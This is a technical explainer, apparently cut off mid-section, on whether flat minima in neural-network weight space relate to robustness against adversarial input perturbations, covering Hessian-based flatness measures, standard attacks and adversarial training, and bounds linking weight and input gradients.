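# Flat minima in weight space and robustness to input perturbations

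## Two kinds of perturbation, and what flatness and robustness mean

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The output depends on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs on a set of examples are mostly right. A small change to either the input or the weights can make the output wrong. A network is at a flat minimum when small changes to its weights barely raise its error. It is adversarially robust when small changes to its input, chosen to cause a mistake, fail to cause one. Since about 2018, researchers have asked whether the two properties are connected, and whether training for one also produces the other.

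### Two landscapes

Write $f(x; w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on an input $x$, and $\ell(f(x;w), y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label $y$. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The average over $n$ unmodified examples is the clean loss:

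$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i; w), y_i).$$

With the data fixed, the loss $L(w+\nu)$ defines a landscape over weight space as the weight perturbation $\nu$ varies. The loss on a single example, $\ell(f(x+\delta; w), y)$, defines a landscape over input space as the input perturbation $\delta$ varies and the weights stay fixed. A data set has one weight landscape but a separate input landscape for each example. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out that an attacker can therefore choose the worst $\delta$ for each image separately, whereas a single $\nu$ changes the loss on all images at once.

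### Flatness

The idea of a flat minimum predates concern about adversarial inputs. In 1994 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, described it as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued from minimum description length, the principle that a model which takes fewer bits to write down tends to do better on new data. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because many of its weights can be specified with only a few digits. On a toy task with 200 noisy training points, ten networks trained with their flatness-seeking algorithm had test errors 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above the best achievable 9.27%, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ordinary training. They sought flatness to improve performance on new data from the same source, not on inputs that had been tampered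 with.

Later authors wanted a number for flatness, and most of them took it from the second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum the gradient is close to zero, so the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the weights, governs the effect of a small step:

$$L(w+\nu) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^{\top} H \nu.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace of $H$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, or the total curvature over all directions. The worst step of length $\rho$ in the weights raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this relation to connect the Hessian to worst-case sharpness. A random step of the same length, with no preferred direction in the space of $d$ weights, raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/d$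 on average.

These two numbers can give opposite rankings of the same minima. In a network with 1,000 weights, a "ravine" might have one eigenvalue equal to 100 and the other 999 equal to zero, while a "bowl" has all 1,000 equal to 1. The worst step of length 1 raises the loss by 50 in the ravine and by 0.5 in the bowl. A random step of length 1 raises it on average by 0.05 in the ravine and by 0.5 in the bowl. The ravine is therefore much sharper than the bowl by $\lambda_{\max}$ but much flatter by the trace.

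Real loss surfaces are only roughly quadratic, so many papers skip the Hessian and measure the rise in loss over a set $B$ of weight perturbations of some finite size:

$$\text{average case: } \mathbb{E}_{\nu \in B}\,[L(w+\nu)] - L(w), \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_{\nu \in B} L(w+\nu) - L(w).$$

One can estimate the average by sampling random perturbations of the weights, and the maximum by taking gradient steps on the weights that increase the loss. Both quantities are called measures of "flatness", although larger values mean a sharper minimum.

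The set $B$ cannot simply be a ball of fixed radius, because weights in one layer may be many times larger than those in the next, and a step that is negligible in one layer can badly damage the network in another. Rescaling causes a further problem in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ does not change the function the network computes. It does change the Hessian, since curvature shrinks by a factor of $\alpha^2$ in the first layer and grows by the same factor in the second. Dinh and colleagues could therefore make $\lambda_{\max}$ arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. The usual remedy is to limit the perturbation of each layer $l$ in proportion to the norm of that layer's weights, $\|\nu^{(l)}\|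 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|$. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, allow random perturbations as large as $\xi = 0.5$, half the norm of each layer, but in worst-case directions they see the loss on attacked inputs climb quickly at $\xi = 0.005$. A Hessian measure can be corrected similarly by multiplying the trace for a single layer by that layer's squared weight norm, which cancels the factors of $\alpha^2$. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, call the resulting quantity relative sharpness.

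### Robustness to input changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label, they searched for the shortest perturbation $r$ such that $x + r$ was still a valid image and the network gave it the wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every sample, on every network they studied. Random noise had no comparable effect. For one small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial distortions averaging 0.065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise three times as strong made it misclassify only 4.3% of the images. Inputs, like weights, therefore have directions in which a small change does great harm, and a test with random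 noise will miss them.

Most later work fixes the size of the perturbation beforehand and asks whether any change within that limit does harm. For images the usual limit is on the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and a standard setting is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may move every one of them by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The permitted images form the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$. The robust loss is the clean loss with every input replaced by the worst one in its ball:

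$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x_i+\delta; w), y_i).$$

Robust error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under some permitted $\delta$, including those it already misclassifies without an attack. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

Robust loss and robust error do not always change together. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct label, since the right class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. Flatness concerns changes in loss, so any argument from flatness to robust error must also connect loss to error.

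For a large network the exact maximum over the ball is out of practical reach, and researchers approximate it with an attack. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$, raising or lowering each pixel according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever it has left it:

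$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t; w), y)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection onto the ball.

An attack may fail to find an adversarial example because it is too weak, so measured robust error is a lower bound on the true robust error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. For example, multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant leaves every label unchanged, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. The loss then looks flat around the image, even though a small perturbation may change the label. To address these failures, they introduced AutoAttack, which combines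 two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. However, AutoAttack stops once it finds a wrong label instead of continuing to maximise the loss, so Stutz and colleagues estimate robust error with AutoAttack and robust loss with PGD.

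Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a min-max problem, over a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta; w), y) \right].$$

For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions. ReLU networks do not meet its conditions, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, with seven PGD steps per update and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training on the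 same architecture. Its accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The min-max objective flattens the input landscape directly because it penalises any rise in loss within the ball, but it does not penalise a rise in loss when the weights move. $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is also a function of $w$, so it has its own weight landscape, and every measure of flatness above can be applied to it by replacing $L$ with $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$. Computing these measures requires repeating the attack at each perturbed $w+\nu$, because the worst $\delta$ for one set of weights may not be the worst for another.

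### Three claims about the connection

The first attempts to link flatness in weight space to robustness against input perturbations were discouraging. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the loss in both weight space and input space for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and saw a clear difference only in input space. Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, expected adversarial training to flatten the weight landscape but found that it made it sharper. A year later, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributed both results to inaccurate plots and reported a strong correlation. That correlation was between the flatness of the robust loss and how well robustness carries over from training data to test data, which is not what most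 people mean when they say that flat minima are robust.

People use that slogan for at least three different claims, and specialists also confuse them. Walter and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, cite the 2020 paper as evidence that sharpness-aware training improves robustness "even without adversarial examples", but that paper's method trains on adversarial examples throughout.

The **clean-flatness claim** holds that flatness of the ordinary (clean) loss makes a network robust to input perturbations. A proof could support it by bounding the effect of an input change in terms of a flatness measure, provided the bound covers perturbations as large as $8/255$ and not just vanishingly small ones. An experiment could also support it by using AutoAttack to measure the robustness of networks that differ in clean flatness and were trained without adversarial examples. A single network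 with a very flat clean loss and a robust error near 100% would refute the claim in its general form. Stutz and colleagues write that one cannot expect clean flatness to correlate with robustness, while Walter and colleagues defend a local version of the claim but reject the global one.

The **robust-flatness claim** holds that flatness of the robust loss makes robustness carry over from training data to test data. Adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust loss or robust error keeps falling on training images but starts to rise on test images. The difference between the training and test values is the robust generalization gap. The intuition is that the test landscape resembles the training landscape with its minimum slightly shifted, and in a wide valley a small shift raises the loss only slightly. Researchers test the claim by measuring flatness and the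 gap together, both over the course of a training run and across training methods. A correlation would fit the claim without proving it, since something like early stopping might reduce sharpness and the gap separately. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good robustness, because a network with 60% robust error on both training and test images has no gap.

The **weight-perturbation claim** is that perturbing the weights during training improves robustness, whatever the reason. The perturbation can be part of adversarial training, as in adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which moves the weights in a loss-increasing direction before each update. It can also be used with clean inputs only, as in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which minimises the clean loss at an adversarially perturbed copy of the weights. Testing the claim requires two training runs, one with the perturbation and one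 without, that match in data, architecture and tuning effort, followed by a strong attack on both models. Lower robust error with the perturbation would establish the claim but leave the mechanism open, because a method designed to find flat minima may have other effects. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives an example from ordinary generalization. For some two-layer ReLU networks, some of the flattest solutions generalize poorly, yet sharpness-minimising algorithms still find solutions that generalize well.

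## How a change to the input can be rewritten as a change to the weights

The clean-flatness claim relates changes in the input $x$ to changes in the weights $w$. For an arbitrary function of $x$ and $w$, the effects of these changes need not be related. In a neural network they are related, because the first layer starts by multiplying the input by a weight matrix. Changing either the input or the matrix changes the product, and the later layers receive only that product.

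### One input

Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each input value. Write the network as $f(x;w) = h(Wx)$, where $h$ stands for everything after the multiplication. If an attacker replaces $x$ with $x+\delta$, the original input produces the same output under a changed matrix $W+V$ provided that

$$W(x+\delta) = (W+V)x, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad Vx = W\delta.$$

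As long as $x$ is not zero, many matrices $V$ satisfy this. The smallest is

$$V = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Any solution has to turn $x$ into $W\delta$, so its norm is at least $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, and this one attains that minimum. If $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector, then

$$\|V\| \le \|W\|_2\,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}.$$

A small relative change to the input therefore has the same effect as some relative change to the weights that is no larger. Ma and Ying (2021) use this construction in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to turn a smoothness condition in weight space into one in input space.

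The identity is exact for perturbations of any size. Walter and colleagues sketch a version for a linear model but warn that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks, so they work with the activations that enter the last layer. At the first layer, the identity holds despite the nonlinearity because $h$ receives the same vector whether the input or the weights change. The identity does assume that $x+\delta$ has the same label as $x$. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) lists this assumption of locally constant labels as a possible limitation of flatness measures based on the Hessian. The robust loss already makes the same assumption inside the $\varepsilon$-ball, so the identity adds no new assumption here.

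Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with a root-mean-square of 0.5, and an attacker moves every value by $8/255$. Then $\|x\| = 0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 27.7$ and $\|\delta\| = (8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. The ratio is about 0.063, so a weight change $V$ of at most 6.3% of $\|W\|_2$ reproduces the attack. This ratio depends on the root-mean-square of the input but not on the number of pixels, which cancels out. If preprocessing subtracts the mean colour and leaves a root-mean-square of 0.25, the figure doubles to 12.5%. An input of all zeros has no matching $V$.

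The size of $V$ also depends on the direction of $\delta$. If the signs of the 3,072 changes are random, $\|W\delta\|$ is typically $8/255$ times the Frobenius norm of $W$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the matching $V$ is only about 0.11% of that norm. Random noise therefore corresponds to a tiny weight change, while a well-aimed attack can correspond to a much larger one. A change of 6.3% is not small for a weight perturbation, since Stutz and colleagues saw damage from worst-case changes of 0.5% to all layers.

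### Many inputs

An attacker chooses a separate $\delta_i$ for each input $x_i$, while a weight perturbation applies the same $V$ to all of them. Suppose each input is a single number, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the first layer is a single weight equal to 1. Changing the weight to $1+v$ shifts the two products by $v$ and $2v$, so no $v$ can reproduce an attack that adds 0.1 to $x_1$ and subtracts 0.1 from $x_2$.

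In general, put the $n$ inputs into the columns of a matrix $X$ and their perturbations into the columns of $\Delta$. A single weight change reproduces the whole attack if

$$VX = W\Delta.$$

When the inputs are linearly independent, which requires $n$ to be no larger than the number $p$ of input values, the smallest solution and its size are

$$V = W\Delta\,(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}, \qquad \|V\|_2 \le \|W\|_2\,\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}(X)}.$$

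Here $\sigma_{\min}(X)$ is the smallest singular value of $X$, which approaches zero as the inputs approach linear dependence. For $n=1$ it equals $\|x\|$, which gives the earlier bound.

Similar images make $\sigma_{\min}(X)$ small. For example, if two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal norm and a cosine similarity of 0.92, the distance between them is 0.4 times that norm. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to $x_1$ and subtracts it from $x_2$, then $V$ must map $x_1 - x_2$ to $2W\delta$, so it must be five times as large as for a single image. In the CIFAR-10 example, this raises the required weight change from at most 6.3% to at most 31%.

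Once $n$ exceeds $p$, an exact solution generally does not exist. The inputs are then linearly dependent, so some coefficients $c_i$, not all zero, give $\sum_i c_i x_i = 0$. Every $V$ satisfies $\sum_i c_i Vx_i = 0$, so the attack would have to satisfy $W\sum_i c_i\delta_i = 0$. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values each, so they satisfy at least 46,928 independent relations of this kind. Each relation imposes a condition on the attack, and perturbations chosen separately for each image need not satisfy these conditions. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is similarly limited. It writes every input change as $Ax_i$ for one shared matrix $A$ and bounds the rise in average loss by $\|A\|^2$ times a flatness measure. For any one input, some $A$ produces a change in any chosen direction, but independent changes at many inputs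 require a large $\|A\|$, and the bound becomes "almost vacuous".

One could instead give each input its own $V_i$. Writing $\ell_i(W+V)$ for the loss on example $i$ after the weight change, and $r$ for the largest weight change needed to match any permitted $\delta$, the two quantities to compare are

$$\max_{\|V\|\le r}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(W+V) \;\;\le\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\; \max_{\|V_i\|\le r} \ell_i(W+V_i).$$

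The left side is the loss that worst-case flatness measures. The identity bounds the robust loss above by the right side. The right side can be up to $n$ times as large as the left, because a weight change that greatly raises the loss on one image may not raise it on the others.

This gives a weak guarantee for perturbations of finite size. Suppose the average loss stays below $\tau$ for every first-layer change of size up to $r$. Losses are never negative, so the loss on any one of the $n$ training images stays below $n\tau$, and by the identity so does its loss under attack. A cross-entropy loss guarantees the right label only if it is below $\ln 2$. With 50,000 images, the average loss must therefore stay under 0.000014 for every weight change in a ball whose radius may be 6.3% of $\|W\|_2$.

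A change to the weights may also have no equivalent change to the input. If the first layer has more units than the input has values, the vectors $W(x+\delta)$ lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the possible outputs, and a random $V$ moves $Wx$ out of that subspace. For example, two units that both compute $1\cdot x$ give the same output for every input. Changing their weights to 1.1 and 0.9 makes their outputs differ, which no input perturbation can do. In a narrower layer, some $\delta$ may match the effect of $V$ at each input, but it can lie far outside the $\varepsilon$-ball. In later layers, a weight perturbation can change how the network processes its hidden activations without changing the activations themselves, whereas an input perturbation can act only through the activations. A minimum can therefore be sharp for reasons unrelated to the input.

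### From input gradients to the Hessian trace

For infinitesimal changes the problem of many inputs goes away. Suppose that the network has a single output number, and let $g$ be the gradient of $h$ with respect to the product $Wx$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x f = W^{\top} g, \qquad \nabla_W f = g\,x^{\top}.$$

The same vector $g$ appears in both. The second gradient has Frobenius norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the first has norm at most $\|W\|_2\|g\|$, so

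$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

To bring in the loss, take the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x_i;w)-y_i)^2$ and write $a_i$ for the gradient of $f(x_i;w)$ with respect to all the weights. The Hessian of the loss on example $i$ is

$$a_i a_i^{\top} + (f(x_i;w)-y_i)\,\nabla_w^2 f(x_i;w).$$

If the network fits every training example exactly, the second term vanishes. The trace of $a_i a_i^\top$ is $\|a_i\|^2$, so the trace of the full Hessian $H$ is the mean of $\|a_i\|^2$. The first-layer weights are only some of the weights, so their part of the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H_W)$, is no larger than the whole. Squaring the gradient inequality and averaging over the training set gives

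$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i\|^2\,\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \|W\|_2^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_W) \;\le\; \|W\|_2^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

Ma and Ying state a slightly looser form, with the smallest $\|x_i\|^2$ moved to the right-hand side. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* makes a similar connection by treating the input as the feature layer.

The trace works where worst-case flatness failed because it accounts for each example's worst direction separately. The matrix $a_i a_i^\top$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $\|a_i\|^2$, which is both its trace and its largest curvature. $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is therefore the average, over examples, of the curvature in each example's own direction of greatest curvature. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the highest average curvature along any one direction shared by all examples. If the $a_i$ are orthogonal and equally long, that eigenvalue is $n$ times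 smaller than the trace.

The middle expression in the bound is also unchanged by the rescaling of ReLU layers that Dinh and colleagues used against Hessian measures, because $\|W\|_2^2$ cancels the change in $\mathrm{Tr}(H_W)$. The expression on the right is not invariant, because the trace over all layers does not change by a compensating factor.

For the CIFAR-10 example, the bound limits the typical first-order change in the output to $0.063\,\|W\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H_W)}$. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, a change of 1 is enough to bring a correct output to zero, so the bound is informative about an attack of size $8/255$ only if $\|W\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H_W)}$ is below about 16. Even then, the bound limits only an average over the training inputs. Up to 1% of them could have a gradient ten times the root-mean-square value, and an attacker who can choose which inputs to attack would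 choose those.

A first-order guarantee can also fail completely at finite distances. Consider a network with one trainable weight $v$,

$$f(x) = 1 - 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(vx - 1.01),$$

trained to $v=1$ on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$. The ReLU is off at that point, so the loss is zero, the Hessian is zero and the input gradient is zero. At $x=1.03$ the output is $-1$, and the label has flipped. The exact identity does register the danger, because keeping $x=1$ and raising $v$ to 1.03 has the same effect. Flatness measured over a finite radius of 3% would therefore reveal the cliff, whereas the Hessian at the minimum cannot.

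The derivation treats every entry of $W$ as a separate weight, but a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of the image. Suppose a filter with a single weight $k$ acts on two pixels and the network subtracts the results, so that $f(x) = kx_1 - kx_2$. On a training image with two equal pixels and the label 0, changing $k$ has no effect and the Hessian is zero, but the input gradient is $(k,-k)$. The inequality therefore fails for the shared weight, although it would hold if the two pixels had separate weights. Ma and Ying count convolutional networks among the models their theory covers, but the proof as it stands does not apply to the shared weights that such networks train.

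The argument also depends on the squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the Hessian can shrink just because the network has become very confident, so a small trace no longer implies a small gradient.

Under the bound, low sharpness limits the input gradients, but a network with high sharpness can still have small ones. For example, under squared loss, a bias added to the output contributes 1 to the trace even if the output doesn't depend on the input and the input gradient is therefore zero.

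### How stochastic gradient descent limits sharpness

If flatness restrains input gradients, we still need to explain why training should end at a flat minimum. Ma and Ying seek an explanation in the stability of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a random batch of $b$ examples and moves the weights against their average gradient, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$. Take a single example and a single weight near a minimum of the squared loss with zero error. If the output changes at rate $a$ with the weight, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta a^2$. When $a^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature, here $a^2$, is at most $2/\eta$.

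For a real network, Ma and Ying replace each example's loss with its quadratic approximation at a minimum $w^*$ that fits all training data. The displacement $u$ from $w^*$ then evolves as

$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{j \in \text{batch}} a_j a_j^{\top}\Big)\,u_t.$$

They call $w^*$ linearly stable of order $k$ if the $k$-th moments of $u_t$ (for $k=1$ its mean, for $k=2$ its mean squares and products) never exceed a constant times their starting values. At a minimum with this property, they prove, each coordinate $a_{i,j}$ of the weight gradients satisfies

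$$\sum_{i=1}^n |a_{i,j}|^{2k} \;\le\; \frac{n}{b}\Big(\frac{2b}{\eta}\Big)^{k}.$$

Together with the link between weight gradients and input gradients, this gives their theorem on input smoothness. If the network has $d$ weights,

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_{2k}^{2k}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2k}} \le \frac{\|W^{\top}\|_{2k}}{\min_i\|x_i\|_{2k}}\Big(\frac{d}{b}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2k}}\sqrt{\frac{2b}{\eta}},$$

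where $\|\cdot\|_{2k}$ is the norm that sums $2k$-th powers, with the matching operator norm for the matrix. For large $k$, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch lowers the limit. For $k=1$ the batch size cancels out.

The number of weights makes the first-order version very loose. The fully connected network in their experiments has about 900,000 weights, and with $\eta=0.1$ the factor multiplying the ratio of norms is about 4,200. For $k=10$ and a batch of 20, the factor falls to about 34. Part of that improvement comes from the change of norm. For large $k$, the $2k$-norm mostly reflects the largest entry of the gradient, whereas the effect of an attack that may alter every pixel depends on the sum of the absolute entries. For images with 784 pixels, that sum can be about 560 times the 20-norm.

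Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, obtains a limit on the trace that does not depend on the number of weights, from a different stability condition. The argument is short. Suppose that one linearised step never increases the expected squared length of the displacement, whatever its direction. If $A$ is the batch average of $a_j a_j^\top$, summing that condition over all perpendicular directions gives

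$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}(A) \ge \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2).$$

The left side is $2T$, where $T$ is the Hessian trace. On the right, $\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)$ is at least the sum of $\|a_j\|^4$ over the batch divided by $b^2$, and its expectation is therefore at least $T^2/b$. Hence $2T \ge \eta T^2/b$, or

$$T \le \frac{2b}{\eta}.$$

Miyagawa proves this on a quotient space, where all weight settings that differ only by a symmetry, such as rescaling the layers, count as a single point. The same algebra works for the ordinary weights.

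With a batch of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, the trace can be at most 400. Ma and Ying measured a first-layer norm of 2.27 late in training, so $\|W\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H)} \le 45$, nearly three times the threshold of 16 from the CIFAR-10 example. Stability alone would therefore not guarantee protection against an attack of $8/255$ for such a network, even on average and to first order. The limit on the trace depends on the learning rate at the end of training, and lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 loosens it a hundredfold.

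Ma and Ying do extend their result to finite perturbations, and this is where the exact identity comes in. They assume that within some distance of $w^*$ the weight gradient at each training point stays below $C$ times its value at $w^*$ plus one. An input change of length $s$ corresponds to a first-layer change of at most $\|W\|_2 s/\|x_i\|$, so as long as that stays within the allowed distance, the output moves by at most

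$$\frac{C\sqrt{p}\,\|W^{\top}\|_{2k}}{\min_i \|x_i\|_{2k}}\Big(\Big(\frac{2nd}{b}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2k}}\sqrt{\frac{2b}{\eta}}+1\Big)\,s.$$

The number of examples $n$ enters because the theorem covers the worst training point, not just the average one. For their fully connected network with 5,000 training images, $k=10$, a batch of 20 and $\eta=0.1$, the factors other than $C$ and the ratio of norms multiply to about 1,500. The result shows how robustness depends on stability, but it is far too loose to certify a network. The constant $C$ must also be large enough to account for any nearby cliffs. In the example with the single weight $v$, it would have to be at least 100 for the condition to hold all the way to the point where the label flips.

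This argument applies to inputs close to a training point. To extend it to new data, Ma and Ying assume that most test inputs lie close to some training input, which is plausible when the data densely fill a low-dimensional surface. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) object in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* that this assumption requires extensive coverage by the training data.

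### Do sharpness and input gradients move together?

An upper bound this loose could hold even if the two quantities were uncorrelated, so the correlation has to be tested separately. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on five classes of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. They also trained a convolutional network on 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and a residual network on 5,000 images from ten classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size and the batch size at a fixed learning rate, with five runs for each setting. After 50,000 or 100,000 steps, they compared the root-mean-square gradients with respect to the weights and the input.

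The two gradients correlated strongly in all three networks, and large learning rates and small batches tended to make both small. The result for the convolutional networks is informative because the proof does not strictly cover their shared weights. But Ma and Ying ran no attacks, so they measured slopes at the training points and not robust error. Learning rate and batch size also affected both gradients, so lowering sharpness by some other method might not have the same effect on the input gradient.

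The factor $\|W\|_2$ could weaken the connection if it grew while sharpness fell. In the fully connected network it rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps, then levelled off, reaching 2.26 after 20,000 steps and 2.27 after 50,000. Ma and Ying note that gradient descent with a small learning rate nearly preserves a balance between consecutive ReLU layers, which stops the first layer from growing alone.

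Chen and colleagues found that the factor causes trouble when one compares separately trained networks. They extended the bound to networks with several outputs, where the largest singular value of the Jacobian (the matrix of input derivatives) replaces the gradient norm:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2 \le \|W\|_2\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\|x_i\|^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}.$$

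Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of data set and architecture, varying learning rate, batch size and random initialisation. The left side of their bound always correlated positively with sharpness. Its correlation with the full right side, however, was negative in some settings, which they attribute to the factors in front of the trace. To fix this, they summed the sensitivity of the output to the input of every layer and derived a bound that uses all the weight matrices. The two sides of that bound correlated positively in every setting. The sum is less closely related to adversarial robustness, though, because an attacker can alter only the input to the first layer.

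Within a single training run, the first-layer norm changes less, and the pattern was clearer. Chen and colleagues tracked VGG-11, a convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness and input sensitivity fell together, and higher learning rates gave lower values of both. The trace formula has some error when the training loss is close to zero but not exactly zero. Chen and colleagues bound this error by the size of the residuals times the network's second derivatives times the number of weights. Because the bound grows with the number of weights, the residuals may have to be very small before the formula is accurate.

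The broadest comparison covers 181 pretrained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the architecture behind most language models. Their developers had trained them with cross-entropy, so Chen and colleagues attached a sigmoid to the outputs and computed sharpness with squared loss. They also scaled sharpness by the size of the weights and sensitivity by the size of the inputs. Lower sharpness generally went with lower sensitivity, but only with this scaling. The MobileViT family and two FastViT models departed from the trend in opposite directions.

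Miyagawa's own tests are much smaller, using two-layer ReLU networks with four input values, trained on 25 points labelled by another small network. In one test, 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied $T \le 2b/\eta$. In another, 28 of 32 networks fitted the training data, and all 28 satisfied the bound on the input gradient. Because the bounds are theorems, these runs mainly check that the assumptions can hold together. In the one run whose training history Miyagawa plots, the trace rose while the training loss fell, so fitting the data sharpened the minimum. He leaves open the extension to cross-entropy and describes the evidence from deep networks as limited.

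## Relative sharpness and the bound on loss change around an input

Relating weights to inputs through the first layer has two problems. Convolutional filters share their weights, and under cross-entropy a small Hessian trace does not imply a small gradient. Using the last layer instead usually avoids the first problem, because in most classifiers that layer is a plain weight matrix. It also makes the second problem easier to study, because the second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss have a short formula there. But an attacker changes the input, not the activations that enter the last layer, so a bound that starts at the last layer also needs a limit on how much the earlier layers amplify a change.

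Write the network as $f(x) = g(w\varphi(x))$. The feature extractor $\varphi$ stands for everything before the last layer and turns $x$ into a vector of $m$ features. The matrix $w$ has $k$ rows, one for each class, and produces $k$ scores. The function $g$ is the softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. For any $m \times m$ matrix $A$,

$$g\big(w(\varphi(x) + A\varphi(x))\big) = g\big((w + wA)\,\varphi(x)\big),$$

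so a change to the features has the same effect as a change to the last layer's weights. This is the first-layer identity applied to the feature space.
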